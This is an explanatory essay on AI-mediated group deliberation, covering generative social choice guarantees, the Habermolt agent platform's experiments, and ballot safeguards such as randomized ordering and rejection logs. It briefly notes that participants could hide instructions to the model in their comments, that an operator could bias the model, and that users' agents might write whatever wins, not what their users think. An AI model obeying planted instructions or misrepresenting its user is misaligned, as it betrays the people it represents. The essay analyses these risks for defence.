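To produce a list of five statements for 100 participants, the process starts with a generative query for a statement that 20 of them would support. It adds that statement to the list and assigns its 20 strongest supporters to it. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, and so on until everyone has a statement.

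If the model answers perfectly, no group of 20 can complain of being left out. That is, no 20 people would all rate some other statement "excellent" or better while all rating their own assigned statement lower, and the same holds for every other rating. Suppose there were such a group. When the first of its members was assigned a statement, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they all rated "excellent" or better. It must therefore have found one that its 20 keenest supporters rated at least as highly. The group's first member was among those supporters, so that member can't have rated their assigned statement lower than "excellent".

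The guarantee covers every possible statement, so it would prevent gatekeeping against any view shared by a fifth of the participants. But the guarantee depends entirely on the model's answers. In tests with GPT-4o, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

Fish and colleagues tried the process on opinions about abortion from 100 US residents, then asked another 100 to rate the five statements. The researchers matched each of these people to a statement, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, the figure was 78. The more elaborate process therefore did only slightly better in this trial, and its main advantage is the guarantee.

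*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the guarantee to a model that makes mistakes. If the model's predictions can be off by one rating level, the process protects a group only against missing a statement more than two levels better. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support that the best ones would get, a group needs 25 people instead of 20 to be protected. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no other process could guarantee much more with an equally inaccurate model. Their version of the process outscored four simpler methods on drug reviews and suggestions for a town, but GPT-4o supplied the ratings, not the people who wrote the texts.

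These results help only if the errors stay small. An operator could instruct the model to underrate any statement that would cost the operator money, and the guarantee would then not protect anyone who wanted a cheaper operator. Boehmer and colleagues warn of biased models and of participants who hide instructions to the model in their comments. They want such systems to inform decisions rather than make them.

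Fish and colleagues propose a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as on the model's list, and they would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a large group left out of it. This would catch an omission only if at least one participant had written down what was missing.

### Who writes and who chooses

On the Habermolt platform, users' AI agents both write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. An agent might therefore write whatever is likely to win instead of what its user thinks. *Habermolt* compared ten designs on the same ten deliberations to see whether separating writing from ranking would help.

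Two AI judges scored the results. For representativeness, they decided whether a design's statement fit the profile and opinion of each agent's user better than a baseline statement that a single model wrote after reading all the opinions. For actionability, they rated each statement from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows five of the designs, with the GPT judge's score first and the Claude judge's second.

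| Who writes | Who chooses | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (baseline) | The same model | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | The same model | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Users' agents | Users' agents (Schulze) | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model, 15 varied statements | Users' agents | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |
| Users' agents, each starting from its user's view | Users' agents | 20%, 37% | 1.8, 1.5 |

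Both judges rated the platform's own design the most representative, so separating the roles didn't help. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings changed little (57% and 88%), which suggests that where the statements came from mattered more than how the rankings were counted. The most specific statements came from a single model with a different prompt, so an operator could make the output vaguer or more precise by editing one sentence of the model's instructions.

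The comparison was uneven because the platform's agents had written and ranked their statements over weeks, while the other designs had one round. No user rated any statement, and the judges disagreed sharply about the specific one. The judges also relied on opinions that the agents had written, and these were often alike. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. A statement that fits such opinions may reflect the model's habits more than the users' views.

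The candidate statements also became too similar, which *Habermolt* calls statement-pool collapse. Telling each agent to start from its own user's view made the pool two to three times as diverse, but the winners were less representative, as the last row of the table shows.

Two details of the count also allow some control over the result. When someone adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents rank it themselves, so a late statement starts with votes that nobody cast. Whoever created the deliberation can close it at any time, so they can choose a moment when their preferred statement is ahead.

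Control can begin even earlier, in the interview from which an agent learns its user's views. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Habermolt's founders, gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The example is hypothetical, but it matches the measured effects of ballot wording. The influence of interview wording is also harder to detect, because everyone sees the same ballot but each user sees only their own interview.

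Users could correct what their agents said for them, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent revised one. The founders also warn that someone could send in several agents, or push one towards an extreme position to shift the result in their favour.

### Safeguards on the ballot

Among the simpler safeguards, listing options in random order has the longest record because of California's ballot lottery. A single draw still gives one option the advantage of being listed first, though the operator can't choose which. If software shuffles the list separately for each member, every option comes first about equally often and the advantage largely cancels out.

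Balietti and colleagues propose hiding the running tally, but their Snapshot data can't show how much this would change the results. The tally would need to be hidden from the operator too. Otherwise the operator alone would know whether to extend the vote, call in supporters or prepare another proposal.

A group could also print competing descriptions, one by a proposal's supporters and one by its opponents. California's official voter guide includes arguments for and against each proposition. The wording experiments described earlier compared single descriptions, so they show how far one slanted description can move a vote but not how much a rival description would correct it. If the operator's model helps one side write its description, the other side needs the same help.

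A public log of rejected options would address gatekeeping, which ordinary voting records don't reveal. For each proposal that didn't reach the ballot, it would record who or what rejected it and why. The case for a log is inferred from this gap in voting records, not from a measured effect. Few members would read hundreds of entries, but the group could vote on a random sample of the rejected proposals. If one in ten would have won a majority, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those 88% of the time.

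An outside auditor could check more than members can. Anyone with the rankings can repeat a Schulze count, but checking a model's shortlist requires the prompts, the members' messages and every draft, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that an independent organisation run the process, much as a voting-systems supplier does for an election. It also calls for outsiders to be able to follow how the group reached its decision, and offers a standard form for assessing the process. These are proposals rather than trial results.

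Their scale of democratic control, from 0 to 5, also shows that an audit of the ballot would miss who decides when to vote and on what question. At level 3, a company can't veto the result of a vote, but it still makes both of those decisions. At level 4, it commits to binding votes that start automatically under set conditions, such as before it releases a new model. At level 5, the members also control the rules for when and how votes take place. An auditor could therefore find every ballot fair at level 3 even if the operator never called a vote on replacing itself.
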